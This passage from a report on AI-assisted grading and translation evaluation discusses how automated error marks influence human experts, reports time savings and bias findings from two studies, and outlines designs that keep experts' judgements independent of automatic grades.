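The translators seem to have followed the machine's suggestions. The machine alone marked 1.51 errors per segment, close to the 1.63 in the final versions and far above the 0.45 that translators marked unaided. When the machine marked exactly one error in a segment, translators changed nothing 62% of the time. The scores they gave were about five points lower than those unaided translators gave. Either unaided translators miss most errors, or the machine's marks led translators to penalise things they would otherwise have accepted.

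The researchers tested whether the translators were paying attention by inserting obvious nonsense into some translations and leaving it unmarked. Translators with machine marks flagged the nonsense in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for unaided translators. But they scored the damaged version lower than the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unaided translators. They also made as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, and accepted fewer suggestions just after a planted error.

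Zouhar and colleagues conclude that overreliance was low. Their results show that the translators kept reading, but are weaker evidence of whether they would reject a plausible false mark. Placing false marks on correct passages would have tested that directly.

The machine's marks can also help decide which segments to send to experts. Zouhar and colleagues found that skipping every segment in which the machine marked no errors would save almost a quarter of the budget and change the order of only one pair of translation systems. Skipping them would be less safe when judging individual segments, because translators marked at least one error in about 12% of the segments the machine had left unmarked.

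Assistance saved somewhat more time in the study of handwritten mathematics. Graders saw the five automatic scores and the model's reasoning, then accepted or changed the provisional score. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues put the saving at about 23% in their abstract and 16% in their introduction. In 12 comparisons of one grader's times with and without assistance, assisted grading ranged from 42% faster to 32% slower.

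The provisional score was the highest of the five automatic scores, to protect students from unfairly low marks. Neither this choice nor the exam rule that gives students the higher of two marks suits AI evaluation, where the average or most common score is fairer.

Savings of 10% to 23% would free 2,500 to 5,750 hours in the example. That is worthwhile, but routing saves far more, and the drawback is that experts' grades are no longer independent of the automatic ones.

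### Keeping experts' judgement independent

The most direct protection is to have experts record a grade before they see the automatic one, then let them revise it. The evaluator keeps both the original and revised grades to see how often experts changed their minds and in which direction. This doesn't speed up the first reading, so it saves time only if the automatic grade replaces a second expert.

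In the example, having one expert grade each of the 50,000 answers takes 12,500 hours. If the expert and the automated grader differ on 20% of answers, and the expert spends five minutes reconsidering each of those, that adds about 830 hours, for a total of roughly 13,300, little more than half of the original 25,000. But an expert who defers too easily to the automated grader adds no independent check, so this design needs deep experts, who deferred less readily than near-experts in the study of research reports described at the start.

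Software can also help experts find evidence without suggesting a grade. It could highlight the passage relevant to each criterion, or open the cited paper at the right page, and leave the expert to decide whether the criterion is met. This should save some searching, though an expert may still overlook whatever the software doesn't highlight.

Whichever design the evaluator chooses, some experts should grade a random subset of answers without assistance, as teaching assistants did for Vanhoyweghen and colleagues. If the differences between assisted and unassisted grades on 200 answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the evaluator can estimate the average effect of the suggestions to within about three points, with 50 hours of grading. Planting a few wrong suggestions among the real ones, as exam boards plant seeds, would also identify experts who accept suggestions uncritically.

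The choice of assistant also matters. When the translators used the GPT-4 marks, they ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first, as did the marking system on its own. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign of bias towards systems that share the assistant's model, and suggest using two different models to produce the marks. They also advise against using assisted grades to test automatic metrics, because those grades are biased towards the metric that supplied the marks.
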